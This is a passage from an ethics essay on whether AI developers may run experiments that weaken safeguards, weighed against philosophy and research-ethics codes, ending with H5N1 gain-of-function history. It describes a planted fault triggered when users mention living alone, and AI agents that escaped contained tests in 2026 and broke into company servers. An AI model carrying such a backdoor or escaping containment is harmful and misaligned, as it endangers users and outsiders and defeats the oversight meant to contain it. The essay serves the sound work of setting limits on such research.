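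Frick allows ignorance as an excuse only when finding out would be too burdensome, and a chatbot company can often search its conversation records easily. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* instead proposes discounting complaints for objective risk but not for ignorance. The depressed users would then have the stronger complaint whether or not anyone had identified them. In *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, Suikkanen combines the two older views by counting both the harms people suffer and the risks they face.

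Compensation could answer part of the users' complaint. Endörfer discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who gains nothing from air travel and loses an arm to falling aircraft debris. Ten million people like him live under flight paths, each with a one-in-a-million chance of such an injury. An airline could pay each of them 50 cents in advance or pay each victim $500,000. The expected value to each person is the same, so an ex ante contractualist has no basis for preferring the second scheme. Endörfer thinks it would be callous to tell the injured Jeb that his 50 cents had settled the matter. On his ex post view, air travel becomes acceptable if victims receive full compensation. An AI developer could also promise full compensation, but a user who took bad advice can't claim it without learning that the model was altered for the experiment. Nothing can compensate someone for dying, and Endörfer adds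 that some conduct remains wrong even when the victim is paid, such as firing a revolver at a stranger's legs and then covering the costs.

Contractualists may also have a reason to favour people who certainly exist, though it supports giving priority to present users less than it first seems to. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, compares two acts with the same expected number of deaths: firing a revolver with one bullet in six chambers at a person, and destroying a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. Zameska would destroy the box, because the person facing the gun is certainly there to demand a justification and the box may be empty. Present users resemble the person facing the gun. But future users of AI will almost certainly exist too, and the uncertainty is about whether a safety method will fail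 them, which makes their situation closer to the gun than to the box.

### Causing harm and failing to prevent it

Many people think causing harm is harder to justify than failing to prevent the same amount of harm. If someone stops taking heart medicine on the advice of a model that a laboratory altered, the laboratory has helped to cause any harm that follows. If a safety method fails in 2030 because nobody tested it, a laboratory that could have run the test has only failed to prevent the harm.

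James Rachels challenged this idea in 1975 with two cases, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems just as bad as Smith, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns what can justify an act, and neither man has any justification. In Quinn's view, people's right not to be harmed is stronger than their right to be helped, so overriding it requires a weightier reason.

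A laboratory might say that weakening a safeguard only removes a barrier to harm and doesn't cause it. Philosophers disagree about such cases. *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015), a review of Woollard's book, mentions the puzzle of someone who pulls a safety net from under a falling person. The comparison doesn't help the laboratory much, because the laboratory also built the model that gives the bad advice, which makes it more like someone who pushes a person off a ledge and takes away the net.

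The distinction is much less clear if the same laboratory will build the later system. Philippa Foot compared a judge who could prevent a deadly riot by framing and executing an innocent man with the driver of a runaway trolley who could steer away from five people and into one. Foot thought the judge must not kill the man, because if he refuses he lets five people die but does not kill them. The driver may turn, because he will kill someone either way and should kill as few people as possible. A university team that harms users to prevent failures in other people's products resembles the judge, whereas a company that harms users now to avoid releasing a dangerous system later can claim to resemble the driver.

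But the driver can't stop the trolley, whereas the company can usually delay its product and cause neither harm.

Philosophers call failing to stop a harm that you have set in motion "letting yourself do harm". If you set a boulder rolling towards a village and walk away while you can still stop it, you fail to prevent the villagers' deaths, but you will also have killed them. *Doing, Allowing, and the Moral Relevance of the Past* (Hanna, 2015) argues that an agent's past behaviour poses a neglected puzzle for anyone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it. *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) summarises the difficulty Hanna found. Arguments that letting yourself do harm is worse than merely allowing harm tend to imply that it is as bad as doing harm, while arguments that it is less bad than doing harm tend to reduce it to merely allowing harm.

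In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh treats these cases as an unusual kind of allowing, in which one's own involvement gives an extra reason to act. On that view, a developer has a stronger duty than an outsider to prevent failures in its own later systems, but that duty is weaker than its duty not to hurt users today. In the thesis *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, Unruh also identifies a problem with agents who create a risk and offset it elsewhere. A developer that endangers some users now and makes others safer later offsets risk in this way, and the people it endangers may not be the people it protects.

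*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?* raises the more basic objection that the distinction between causing harm and allowing it doesn't matter in the right way to potential victims. Someone injured by a failed safety method in 2030 would hardly be consoled to learn that the laboratory had only allowed the injury. Defenders of the distinction can answer that without it, other people could use your body and mind whenever doing so would prevent greater harm elsewhere.

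### Using people as means

Opponents often say that a public experiment uses people as a means to someone else's project. This complaint applies to some experiments much better than others. If researchers measure whether users in one arm of a trial stop taking their medicine, the harm is part of the data, and a trial in which nobody suffered would yield less information. If they count only the model's bad answers, they need the users' conversations but do not need anyone to be harmed. If a model breaks out of a contained test and damages a company's server, the damage is a side effect rather than a use of the company, so the company's complaint has to be about recklessness.

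The usual reply is that medical researchers also use people as means, and that this is acceptable when they freely agree to it. This largely turns the objection into one about consent, and it doesn't justify a developer exposing users to risk without telling them.

Judith Jarvis Thomson suggested another test in 2008. A bystander at a railway switch can send a trolley away from five people and towards one stranger, or towards himself. Few people would choose to die, and Thomson argued that someone unwilling to make the sacrifice may not impose it on a stranger, just as he may not steal a wallet to give to charity. William Fitzpatrick replied that morality can't demand that anyone give up his own life, and that killing the stranger may still be justified because it saves four lives overall. His reply is less useful to an AI developer, because a one-in-a-million risk is not an extreme sacrifice.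 The developer could ask its own executives and staff to use arm B first. If they refused, the developer would have difficulty explaining why the public should accept the same risk without being asked.

### Benefits at the end of a long chain

The harm from a public experiment is near-term, while the benefit depends on a series of later events. Researchers must find the fault and report it clearly, developers must believe the result and change their methods, and the change must work in systems not yet built. If each of these five steps has a 50% chance, the benefit arrives about 3% of the time. If each chance is really 30%, that falls to about 0.2%. Overestimating each step by 20 percentage points therefore makes the benefit look about 13 times more likely than it is.

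The next table shows how much the estimate depends on the chance that a result changes practice. It keeps the other illustrative figures from the value-of-information formula, with 100,000 people seriously harmed as the possible loss. It assumes that false alarms do damage only when somebody acts on them, so the expected damage from them falls in proportion to that chance.

| Chance that the result changes practice | Expected later harm prevented | Expected cost of false alarms | Most present harm the test could justify |
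|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 300 people | 40 people | 260 people |
| 10% | 100 | 13 | 87 |
| 3% | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 | 9 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A test expected to hurt ten people is within the limit at 3% but exceeds it at 1%. These figures are the most harm a test could justify for someone who adds up harms across people and treats causing harm as no worse than allowing it. Anyone who thinks causing harm is twice as hard to justify as allowing it would halve the last column.

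Supporters can reply that a developer can raise the chance of later benefit by committing beforehand to act on the test's result. Without a public commitment, others can only guess how high that chance is.

### Not knowing whether the effects are good

Opponents can also argue that nobody knows whether the later effects are good or bad overall, let alone how large they are. James Lenman made a general version of this argument in 2000, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, “Consequentialism and Cluelessness”* (2009) sets it out step by step. He argued that many acts affect which people will later exist, and that those people's lives have vast effects that no one can trace. The consequences we can foresee are a tiny part of the whole, so knowing them does little to help us judge which act is best.

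Greaves, in *Cluelessness* (2016), thinks this argument fails in simple cases. Helping an old lady across the road could lead to the birth of a murderous dictator, but refusing to help could do so just as plausibly. A sensible person has no reason to expect one rather than the other, and so gives them equal probability. The two possibilities then cancel out, and the benefit to the old lady remains.

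Greaves finds the problem harder when there are real reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Handing out bednets prevents children from dying of malaria. It also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments don't mirror each other as the stories about the dictator do, so we can't simply assume they cancel out.

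Safeguard-lowering experiments fit this harder description. A published result might lead developers to repair a dangerous method, or it might teach criminals how to undo it. A reassuring result might save money on needless precautions, or it might encourage a company to release a more powerful system too soon. Suppose that on some reasonable estimates the experiment spares 300 people and on others it harms 200. Greaves considers several rules for someone who can't settle on one estimate:

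- On a liberal rule, an act is permissible unless some alternative is better on every reasonable estimate. Both running and refusing the experiment are permissible.
- On a restrictive rule, an act is permissible only if no alternative is better on any reasonable estimate. Neither choice is permissible.
- On a third rule, there is no fact about whether either choice is permissible.

None of these rules requires the experiment, which is a difficulty for its supporters, but none singles it out as wrong either. Opponents can't solve this problem by ignoring the distant effects and counting only present harm, because the conflicting reasons don't cancel out.

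*Clues for Consequentialists* (2014) offers supporters a partial answer. People may be unable to trace the effects of one act but still have good evidence that certain patterns of action tend to turn out well. Checking safety methods before relying on them is plausibly one such pattern. That supports testing in general more than it supports any unusually harmful test. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, however, argues that Greaves's line between simple and hard cases can't be drawn, and that the problem is therefore worse than Greaves believes.

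### Tiny chances of vast benefit

Some supporters of AI safety research appeal to the chance of preventing human extinction. An experiment with a one-in-a-billion chance of doing so would save eight lives on average, counting only the eight billion people now alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has estimated that Earth could hold 10 million billion people in the future. If these people are counted, the average rises to 10 million lives, and harming millions of people today for the sake of the same experiment could seem justified.

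In philosophy, "fanaticism" is the view that a tiny chance of a large enough benefit is better than a modest benefit for certain. Riley Harris, in *Summary*, gives the example of a donor with £1,500. The donor could buy mosquito nets and probably save a life, or fund a project to create valuable lives in computer simulations, which would almost certainly fail but would do enormous good if it worked. A fanatic would fund the simulations if the possible good were large enough.

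*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) accepts this conclusion because the alternatives seem worse. If you ignore any probability below some threshold, a minute change in probability across that threshold could reverse your decision. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism must accept either this absurd sensitivity or inconsistent rankings of gambles with the same structure, and must also let their choices depend on remote events they can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

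Critics, including Bottomley and Williamson (2024) in *On the Offense against Fanaticism*, still debate the argument. The mathematician Olle Häggström is wary of relying on such sums even when they favour caution. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of an AI model killing everyone amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. He gives that figure serious weight but would not forbid a release on that basis alone, because he thinks the decision theory for tiny probabilities is too unsettled. He also notes that anyone who took the largest estimates of future population literally could hardly cross a street, since even that has a tiny chance of starting a catastrophe.

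The fanaticism objection applies when a developer can defend an experiment only by multiplying a tiny probability by the value of humanity's entire future. It doesn't apply to every argument that appeals to high stakes. For example, a 1.5% chance of preventing serious harm to 20,000 people is small, but people buy insurance against less likely events.

### The developer as judge

The developer usually supplies the probabilities in these calculations. Suppose an honest but slightly optimistic developer sets each of the four fractions in the value-of-information formula 50% too high. The errors multiply, so a test that seems to spare 300 people really spares 59.

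Häggström compares AI developers to a taxi driver who offers to jump the gap in a rising bridge, which would save five minutes at a 1% risk of killing you, two members of your family and the driver. You would refuse, but the driver at least asked. Häggström objects that the heads of AI companies take risks with everyone's lives and ask almost nobody. He suggests they go ahead for reasons that include commercial pressure, a belief that others will build the technology anyway, and confidence that their own company can handle it. All of these could also distort a company's judgement of an experiment.

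Häggström calls for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. He doesn't think asking each person would work, because if everyone had a veto, no large project could proceed, and if some people lacked one, they would bear the risk without having agreed to it. An election is poorly suited to approving a single experiment, but voters could delegate that task to a public body.

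Häggström also warns against judging each risk separately. If every new AI model carried a 2% chance of destroying humanity, each release might seem tolerable to some people, yet after 35 releases extinction would be more likely than not. Smaller harms add up in the same way. A million users might accept one experiment that is expected to hurt one of them, but if ten companies each ran ten such experiments a year, they would hurt about 100 people a year, and no single company would see the total.

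A conflict of interest is a reason for someone else to check the developer's estimate, but it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. A developer could also be biased against running experiments. A company with a profitable chatbot, for example, may prefer not to discover that its safety training only hides a fault, so an outside judge might need to demand some tests as well as stop others. Häggström wants developers to show that a system is safe before they release it, and that may itself require experiments on models with weaker safeguards.

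### Vaccine trials and ordinary product releases

Supporters of testing reply that all of these objections seem to forbid too much. In a vaccine trial, researchers expose volunteers to an unproven product largely for the benefit of other people. The researchers cause any injuries, the benefit may never come, and the manufacturer hopes to profit. Ordinary software releases raise similar problems. If a chatbot update gives each of a billion users a one-in-a-million chance of serious harm, it will hurt about 1,000 of them. Elizabeth Ashford, whom Endörfer discusses, made the general point that avoiding every remote risk to people who gain nothing from it would be extremely burdensome.

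This reply poses the biggest problem for the strict ex post view. That view would forbid the chatbot update unless victims received enough compensation, and would forbid it outright if some of them were likely to die and nobody else stood to lose anything comparable. Endörfer accepts some conclusions of this kind and suggests that planes perhaps shouldn't fly over homes if their operators can't compensate the people below, though few governments apply such a standard.

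The ex ante version of the complaint about consent avoids the problem. Volunteers in a vaccine trial have agreed to take part, and people who use an updated chatbot get a product that may be worth the small risk to them. Users of arm B, however, get a less safe model than the developer could have given them. Their case fits a principle Endörfer quotes from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, that people can reasonably reject a risk if a similar benefit was available at a lower risk. If a sealed test or a group of volunteers could answer the question nearly as well, users can reject the public experiment without having to reject vaccines or software.

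The distinction between causing and allowing harm can't rule out every experiment that causes harm, since we accept some harm from drug and software companies. But it can require a stronger justification for exposing people to risk without their consent. Volunteers can waive their right not to be harmed, as trial participants do, but a stranger whose server is attacked by an AI agent hasn't waived that right. The objection to using people as means likewise applies only to people who haven't consented.

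Doubts about speculative benefits also mostly avoid the reply, because their strength depends on how speculative the benefit is. A large vaccine trial measures whether the vaccine protects people, and regulators use the result to decide whether to approve it. An AI experiment could come close to this if the developer bound itself to act on the result, but one that might somehow influence the field in ten years could justify very little harm. Lenman's general argument has no such limit, so it would apply to vaccine trials, chatbots and helping old ladies across roads.

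The comparison with vaccines strengthens the objection about biased judges, because drug companies need outside approval before they test a product on people, while most software companies need none before they release an update. Supporters of AI experiments may point out that releasing software without approval is normal in the industry, but a critic can reply that some ordinary releases should need approval too.

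## The middle position: permitted if research ethics conditions are met

Medical researchers regularly expose volunteers to risk for other people's benefit. Few people want to ban this or make it compulsory, but most want it to meet certain conditions. The middle position treats experiments that lower safeguards the same way. Researchers may run a study that meets the conditions, though they have no general duty to, and they must not run one that fails them.

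This position draws on both sides of the dispute. The Belmont Report, written by a US national commission in 1979 (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*), cites the physiologist Claude Bernard's view that nobody should injure one person, whatever the benefit to others. It adds that avoiding harm requires learning what is harmful, and that people may face risks while researchers find out.

Research ethics conditions developed more in response to scandals than from moral theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* finds "surprisingly little philosophical analysis" of when it is acceptable to expose some people to risk for others. Anyone can use the resulting codes as ethical tests, whether or not they legally bind an AI company.

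### Five codes and what they require

*The Nuremberg Code* comes from the trial of Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. Its ten points begin with voluntary consent. An experiment must also be expected to yield results "unprocurable by other methods" and build on animal studies, so that researchers learn what they can before they put anyone at risk. For AI, a sealed laboratory test could serve as the animal study. The Code forbids experiments that researchers have reason to believe will kill or disable someone, "except, perhaps" when the experimenters are also subjects. That exception resembles the suggestion that a developer's own executives should use arm B, the model with reduced safety training, before the public does.

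The Belmont Report rests on three principles. Respect for persons means letting people decide for themselves and protecting those who can't. Beneficence means avoiding harm and seeking the best balance of benefit and harm. Justice means sharing the burdens and benefits of research fairly.

The World Medical Association's latest revision of its Declaration of Helsinki, from 2024, keeps a form of the rule that Harris attacked: the search for knowledge can never take precedence over the rights and interests of individual participants. It adds that researchers must uphold its principles even in public health emergencies, when the need for new knowledge may be urgent. A developer that accepts the Declaration therefore can't argue that the urgency of the danger from AI justifies skipping consent.

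The health research guidelines that the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) revised in 2016 require every study to have social value. Even a rigorous experiment has no social value if earlier research has already answered its question, so a developer could not justify repeating a risky test merely because it had designed the test well. *Social value*, a book chapter on this requirement, notes that many scholars trace it to the Nuremberg Code, and stresses that social value can't excuse mistreatment or injustice.

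*The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally et al., 2012) adapted the Belmont principles to research on computers and networks. It added a fourth principle, respect for law and the public interest, which requires researchers to check the law, be open about their methods and results, and answer for their actions.

| Code | Consent | Minimising risk | Risk against benefit | Fair selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
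| Nuremberg Code | Essential in every case | Avoid unnecessary suffering, and stop if death or injury becomes likely | Risk may not exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem | No rule |
| Belmont Report | Informed and voluntary; researchers may hold back some details if the hidden risks are minimal | Ask whether the study needs people at all, then keep only the risks it needs | Benefits to society count, but risks to participants normally carry special weight | Don't choose people because they are easy to find or manipulate |
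| Declaration of Helsinki (2024) | Free and informed, in plain language | Reduce risks and monitor them throughout | The objective must outweigh the risks and burdens to participants | Study vulnerable groups only if the research meets their needs; weigh the harm of leaving them out |
| CIOMS guidelines (2016) | Informed; a committee may waive it for valuable, minimal-risk studies that are otherwise impracticable | Minimise the risks of each procedure | Judge each procedure, then the whole study | Groups unlikely to benefit should not carry a disproportionate burden |
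| Menlo Report | Informed; a committee may waive it if the risk is minimal | Reduce harm and prepare to repair it | Weigh risks and benefits for everyone affected | Don't target groups arbitrarily or for convenience |

Accepting an AI company's terms of service would not satisfy the consent requirements in the US rules on research with people (Department of Health and Human Services [HHS], 2021). Under those rules, consent must begin with a short statement of the key facts that would help someone decide whether to take part. It must also describe foreseeable risks, and it may not ask people to give up their legal rights. *The Menlo Report* adds that consent to one research purpose doesn't cover another, and that offering better service to people who join, or worse service to people who refuse, undermines voluntary choice. So users would not count as volunteers if a developer made arm B the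 only free version of its chatbot.

Researchers sometimes need to hide part of a study to keep it valid. The Belmont Report allows this if the secrecy is necessary, if the undisclosed risks are no more than minimal, and if the researchers plan to explain the study to participants afterwards where appropriate. Under that rule, a developer could decline to tell volunteers which model they had, but it would have to tell them that some would get a model with weaker safety training.

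The codes are vaguest about how much benefit justifies how much risk. *When Is Social Value Proportionate to Research Risks?* argues that existing scholarship doesn't explain what makes risks proportionate to benefits, and proposes that committees calculate a ratio of expected health effects. In the illustrative figures from the argument from stakes, a test harms ten people and spares 300, which is a ratio of 30 to 1. Halving each of the four fractions in that calculation cuts the ratio to about 2 to 1. Calculating a ratio would make committees state their assumptions, but in AI safety those assumptions are mostly guesses.

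### Excluding the long-range effects of knowledge

The US rule on weighing risk and benefit, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), affects any argument that rests on long-term safety. It requires an ethics committee, which US law calls an institutional review board, to find that the risks to participants are reasonable in relation to any benefit they can expect and the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. But the committee should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research," such as effects on public policy, among the research risks for which it is responsible.

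Taken literally, the exclusion covers only risks. Suppose researchers expect a public trial of arm B to harm ten users now and spare 300 people later. They also expect its published results to harm another 400 people by teaching criminals how to undo safety training. A committee could then count the 300 people spared as part of the importance of the knowledge and ignore the 400 harmed. The trial would seem to spare a net 290 people when it would harm a net 110.

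An even-handed reading leaves out both figures. The committee would weigh the ten injured users against the importance of learning whether safety training lasts, without converting that importance into a number of people saved. The usual reason for the exclusion supports this reading, though the wording of the rule doesn't require it. In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advises HHS on research with people, explains that long-range harms fall outside a board's remit because they are speculative and depend on many later events. The later benefits of an AI safety experiment are speculative for the same reason.

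On the even-handed reading, the committee excludes most of the value-of-information formula because most of its terms concern how the knowledge is applied: whether a result changes what developers do, how much loss the change averts and how large that loss would have been. The committee can still consider whether the experiment's design is likely to distinguish a removed tendency from a hidden one, and how serious the problem is. A committee values knowledge about a heart drug because heart disease kills people, and it can value knowledge about safety training because more than a billion people use AI.

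The seriousness of a problem therefore counts in a study's favor, but a predicted chain of events through which the study would help to solve it doesn't. The line between the two is blurred, but it clearly excludes extreme claims, such as those made by multiplying a small probability by the population of the distant future. Long-term safety can give a study social value, but a forecast of lives saved can't be weighed against a number of injured users.

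Supporters of a duty to test will object that excluding long-range effects ignores the main reason for running the experiment. They have a point, since someone should consider whether a study could prevent a disaster or help to cause one. The exclusion applies only to the research ethics committee, so a government or the developer's own leadership can still weigh those effects. But the committee's approval then can't show that the long-range effects are acceptable.

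Under the same rule, committees should count only the risks and benefits that result from the research, not those of treatment that participants would receive anyway. If arm A of the three-arm experiment is the ordinary product, the only harmful answers that count against the experiment are those arm B produces beyond what arm A would have produced.

### The gap for people outside the study

US rules define a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains information, either by interacting with that person or by using identifiable private records. Users whose conversations a developer studies can fit this definition. If an escaped AI agent attacks a company's server, neither the company nor its customers fit it. A volunteer who chats with a model in an experiment gets a consent form, a right to leave and a committee to protect their interests, while the company gets none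 of these.

Medical research has the same gap. From 1975 the US government compensated 22 wives, 17 children and two grandchildren of men in the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors had left Black men's syphilis untreated. The relatives had probably caught the disease from the men, but none of them had been subjects. The federal rules written since then require reports of unexpected problems that involve risks to "subjects or others", and they protect fetuses in research on pregnancy. SACHRP found that the rules otherwise don't address people outside the study, and that the criteria for approving research mention only risks to subjects.

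Bioethicists began to examine this gap closely in the 2000s. In 2005 Jonathan Kimmelman wrote about research risks to bystanders, and in 2006 David Resnik and Richard Sharp discussed the protection of third parties. In 2007 Daniel Hausman asked whether ethics committees should address such risks at all. SACHRP draws its examples from the first two papers. A patient in a gene therapy trial may pass on the virus that carries the treatment. A study of household pests may expose everyone in the home to pesticide. A genetic study of dementia may reveal a relative's risk of the disease to someone who never agreed to learn it.

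Committees could say that these risks are somebody else's job, because the rules don't assign them and because employers, courts and safety inspectors already deal with many of them. SACHRP accepts that boards can take on too much, but denies that this justifies ignoring outsiders. It recommends that boards identify and reduce risks to them, especially when people don't know about the risk and can't protect themselves. It also proposes limits, based on four features of the risk:

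- **Probability:** how likely the harm is.
- **Magnitude:** how serious it would be. Boards should look only at risks greater than those of daily life.
- **Foreseeability:** whether researchers could have predicted the harm. SACHRP thinks they ordinarily can't predict something that has never happened before.
- **Causal proximity:** how directly the harm comes from the research. If a study of aggression in young offenders' brothers stigmatises their families, the harm is direct. If politicians later use the findings to put such families under surveillance, it is remote.

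An AI agent that escapes a test and breaks into a company's server does direct harm, which can be serious. Researchers might have called this harm unforeseeable before the break-ins of 2026, but they can't now. Under SACHRP's limits, a committee's remit would therefore include the escape of a capable agent, but probably not the jobs lost if the company later failed.

*The Menlo Report* goes further. It says researchers should ask whether their work could harm people, rather than whether it involves human subjects, and its first principle includes respect for people who "are not targets of research yet are impacted". It also says researchers should consider how criminals might use published results. SACHRP's approach would often treat that danger as a remote effect of applying knowledge. The Menlo approach fits AI safety better, because a paper on how to undo safety training may be more dangerous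 than the experiment it describes.

*The Menlo Report* discusses a case similar to a contained AI test. A researcher who studies live malicious software may have to run it and watch it communicate with the criminals who control it. Even behind several layers of protection, the software could infect other people's computers. The report would have a committee weigh that risk against the value of the knowledge, taking into account the crashes and infections that users already experience every day. Comparing the risk with everyday ones can show that a possible harm is small, but the victim may still have grounds for complaint. Criminals attack company servers constantly, for example, but that doesn't entitle a researcher to add another attack.

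Third parties usually can't consent, because nobody knows in advance who they will be. The Menlo Report suggests that researchers instead plan for the worst case, prepare a list of whom to contact, and warn service providers when they can't reach each affected person. In some cases, a network's owner may be able to consent on its customers' behalf. An AI laboratory could adopt these protections by getting the test site owner's agreement, keeping complete logs, and deciding beforehand who will call a victim and how soon.

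*Bystander risk, social value, and ethics of human research* (Shah, Kimmelman and colleagues, 2018) argues that existing oversight deals poorly with risks to bystanders, and with studies that have substantial risks, no direct benefit to participants and a social value that depends on circumstances. The team faced both problems while advising on whether researchers could deliberately infect volunteers with the Zika virus. According to The Hastings Center, the panel thought such a trial could be justified in principle, but not at that time, because it might not speed up a vaccine enough. For studies that raise both problems, the team proposed that a small group of experts, drawn from a national database, judge the study's merit and the precautions it needs, then publish its opinion (University of Washington, *Clinical trials’ ethical liability*).

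A public or poorly contained AI experiment endangers outsiders, and its value depends on whether developers still rely on the safety method it tests when the results arrive and whether they are willing to change it.

### Which arms pass at each grade of exposure

The three-arm experiment compares a model with standard safety training (arm A), one with reduced safety training (arm B), and one with a planted fault followed by standard safety training (arm C). The table shows how the conditions apply to each arm. The verdicts are judgements, and a committee could reasonably reach different ones in the middle rows.

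| Grade | Arm A | Arm B | Arm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Sealed laboratory model | Pass | Pass | Pass, with strict control of the model's files |
| 2. Contained test | Pass if the containment suits the model's abilities | Pass if outsiders have also checked the containment | Same as arm B |
| 3. Agent on the live internet | Pass with narrow permissions, monitoring and a means of stopping it | Fail, unless it can reach only sites whose owners agree | Fail |
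| 4. Product in public use | Pass before the further training, fail after it | Fail for ordinary users; possible for informed volunteers | Fail |

At grade 1 nobody outside the laboratory is at risk, so the codes require little beyond a worthwhile question and sound methods. Staff who read disturbing outputs should know what to expect and be free to stop. Under the Nuremberg condition that results be unobtainable by other means, a developer cannot justify the more dangerous grades if the sealed test answers the question, so the sealed test is the natural starting point.

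At grade 2, whether an experiment is permissible depends on how well the model is contained. A small model that can only write text needs much less containment than an agent that can find and exploit software flaws. In arms B and C, someone outside the team needs to check the containment, because a mistake in it would release a model whose remaining safeguards are weak or unknown. In arm C, researchers should assume that the planted fault has survived, since they are running the test to find out whether it has.

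At grade 3, the researchers choose to let the model act among people who haven't agreed to take part. Arm A can pass if, for example, the agent can read public pages but can't log in, post or send files. Arm B could pass on a set of websites whose owners had accepted the risk, although that would make the test more like grade 2. Arm C fails because nobody can estimate how often the fault will appear, and the researchers could answer much the same question using a replica of the websites.

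Arm A receives a grade 4 verdict even though it has the developer's full safety training, because in the invented figures, further training on unrelated material raises its harmful answers from 10 to 70 per 1,000. Releasing the retrained model to the public would cause 600 extra harmful answers in 10,000 conversations, nearly as many as the 700 from arm B before retraining. A developer that further trains its chatbot for ordinary reasons might cause the same damage without running an experiment, so it should repeat its safety tests after each update.

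Arm B fails these conditions in public use because its users would face more than minimal risk without agreeing to it. A committee couldn't waive consent, since the codes that allow a waiver restrict it to minimal-risk research. Adult volunteers who understood the danger could use arm B if a sealed test couldn't answer the question. The developer would have to exclude people who might act on bad medical advice, monitor the results during the trial, and stop it if anyone came to serious harm. It would also have to consider the volunteers' families, who might hear the advice second-hand.

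Arm C can't meet research ethics conditions in public use, even with volunteers. If the researchers told volunteers about the planted fault, the volunteers would no longer behave like ordinary users, and the trial would lose its advantage over a sealed test. If they kept it secret, they would be hiding a serious risk, which the Belmont Report's rule on incomplete disclosure forbids. Triggering the fault when a user mentions living alone also breaks the rules on fair selection, because the danger falls on people who are ill and have nobody at home to question the advice.

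### What researchers might owe the model

A sealed test cannot harm anyone outside the laboratory, but some experimenters think it might harm the model itself. The research codes offer no guidance on this because they protect only people.

*A testable framework for AI alignment* proposes training one version of a model under a threat of shutdown or punishment, and putting another under sustained pressure to abandon what it has learned. Because this might wrong the models, it also proposes keeping the threats and pressure as mild and brief as the comparison allows, and never using the threatened version in a product. It doesn't settle who should decide what standing such a model has.

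Tagliabue and Dung (2025), in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, looked for a way to measure whether a model's treatment is good or bad for it. They asked several of Anthropic's Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each model explore four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters. One room held letters on the model's stated interests, one held coding problems, one held repetitive tasks and one held criticism and belittling remarks. The researchers also tested whether costs and rewards changed the models' choices. They found reliable correlations between the models' stated preferences and their choices, although some models were more consistent than others. In a second experiment, models changed their answers to a questionnaire about well-being when the researchers altered the prompts without changing their meaning.

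Tagliabue and Dung remain uncertain whether their methods measure welfare at all. They assumed for the study that the models might be capable of welfare. A model could show consistent preferences without having any experiences. The evidence is too weak to justify forbidding a sealed version of arm B or C, neither of which requires threatening the model, but it does give researchers a reason to take precautions that require little effort. For example, Tagliabue and Dung mention that Anthropic already lets some Claude models end abusive conversations.

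### Whether ethics committees would block useful work

Critics of research ethics committees object that they were built for drug trials and would slow down AI safety work that endangers nobody. A committee might demand consent forms for an experiment without participants, or take months to approve a test of a model that will be obsolete by then. Delay can also lead to deaths, as it could have when ethics concerns nearly stopped the expansion of the hospital infection programme. The Menlo Report supports part of this objection, warning that trying to avert every risk can have "a chilling effect on beneficial research".

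The best reply is to match the review to the risk. HHS rules already allow expedited review of many minimal-risk studies, in which the committee's chair or one experienced member can approve a study alone, though only the full committee can reject it. SACHRP proposes that boards ignore risks to outsiders that are no greater than those of daily life, and Shah and colleagues would reserve their special panel for studies with substantial risks and doubtful social value. Under a similar system, a sealed test of a small model might need only a short checklist, while a test of a live agent would need a full review.

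Quick review works only if someone categorizes each study correctly. The Menlo Report warns that committees without computing expertise may miss real dangers and exempt risky studies by mistake. For AI, missing dangers is at least as serious a concern as excessive caution, because the tests that led to the 2026 break-ins looked contained when they began. US committees can invite outside experts, who may advise but not vote. Hospitals and universities also leave some technical risks to specialists, such as the biosafety committees that review work with dangerous organisms. An AI laboratory could have a security team from outside the project inspect the containment, so that the ethics committee doesn't have to judge it alone.

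Even a well-run committee would cause some delay. But if experiments that expose more people get longer reviews, researchers have a reason to choose the safest design that can answer their question.

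## How virology and vaccine research handled the same dispute

Since 2011, virologists have argued about gain-of-function research that makes pathogens more dangerous. Supporters say equally dangerous pathogens may emerge naturally without warning, and opponents say a laboratory accident could cause the disaster the research is meant to prevent. The US government paused this research, allowed it to resume under review, and then banned federal funding for the most dangerous kinds.

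### The H5N1 experiments

The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. *COVID‐19 and the gain of function debates* explains that two laboratories wanted to find genetic markers of spread between mammals, so that health authorities could watch for them in wild and farmed birds. The teams were led by Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the University of Tokyo.

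Fouchier's team genetically altered H5N1 and then passed it from ferret to ferret until it spread between them through the air. They used ferrets because the animals catch and spread flu much as people do. Kawaoka's team combined H5N1 with an H1N1 flu virus and got a similar result. According to Doherty and Thomas (2012), in *Dangerous for ferrets*, Kawaoka's starting virus had modifications that might be expected to make it less virulent, so the two teams took different risks to answer much the same question.

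Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* notes that all the mutations in his virus already existed in natural bird flu strains, though not all in the same strain. This could mean H5N1 was on its way to becoming contagious in people, but as far as anyone knew, the complete combination existed only in a laboratory.

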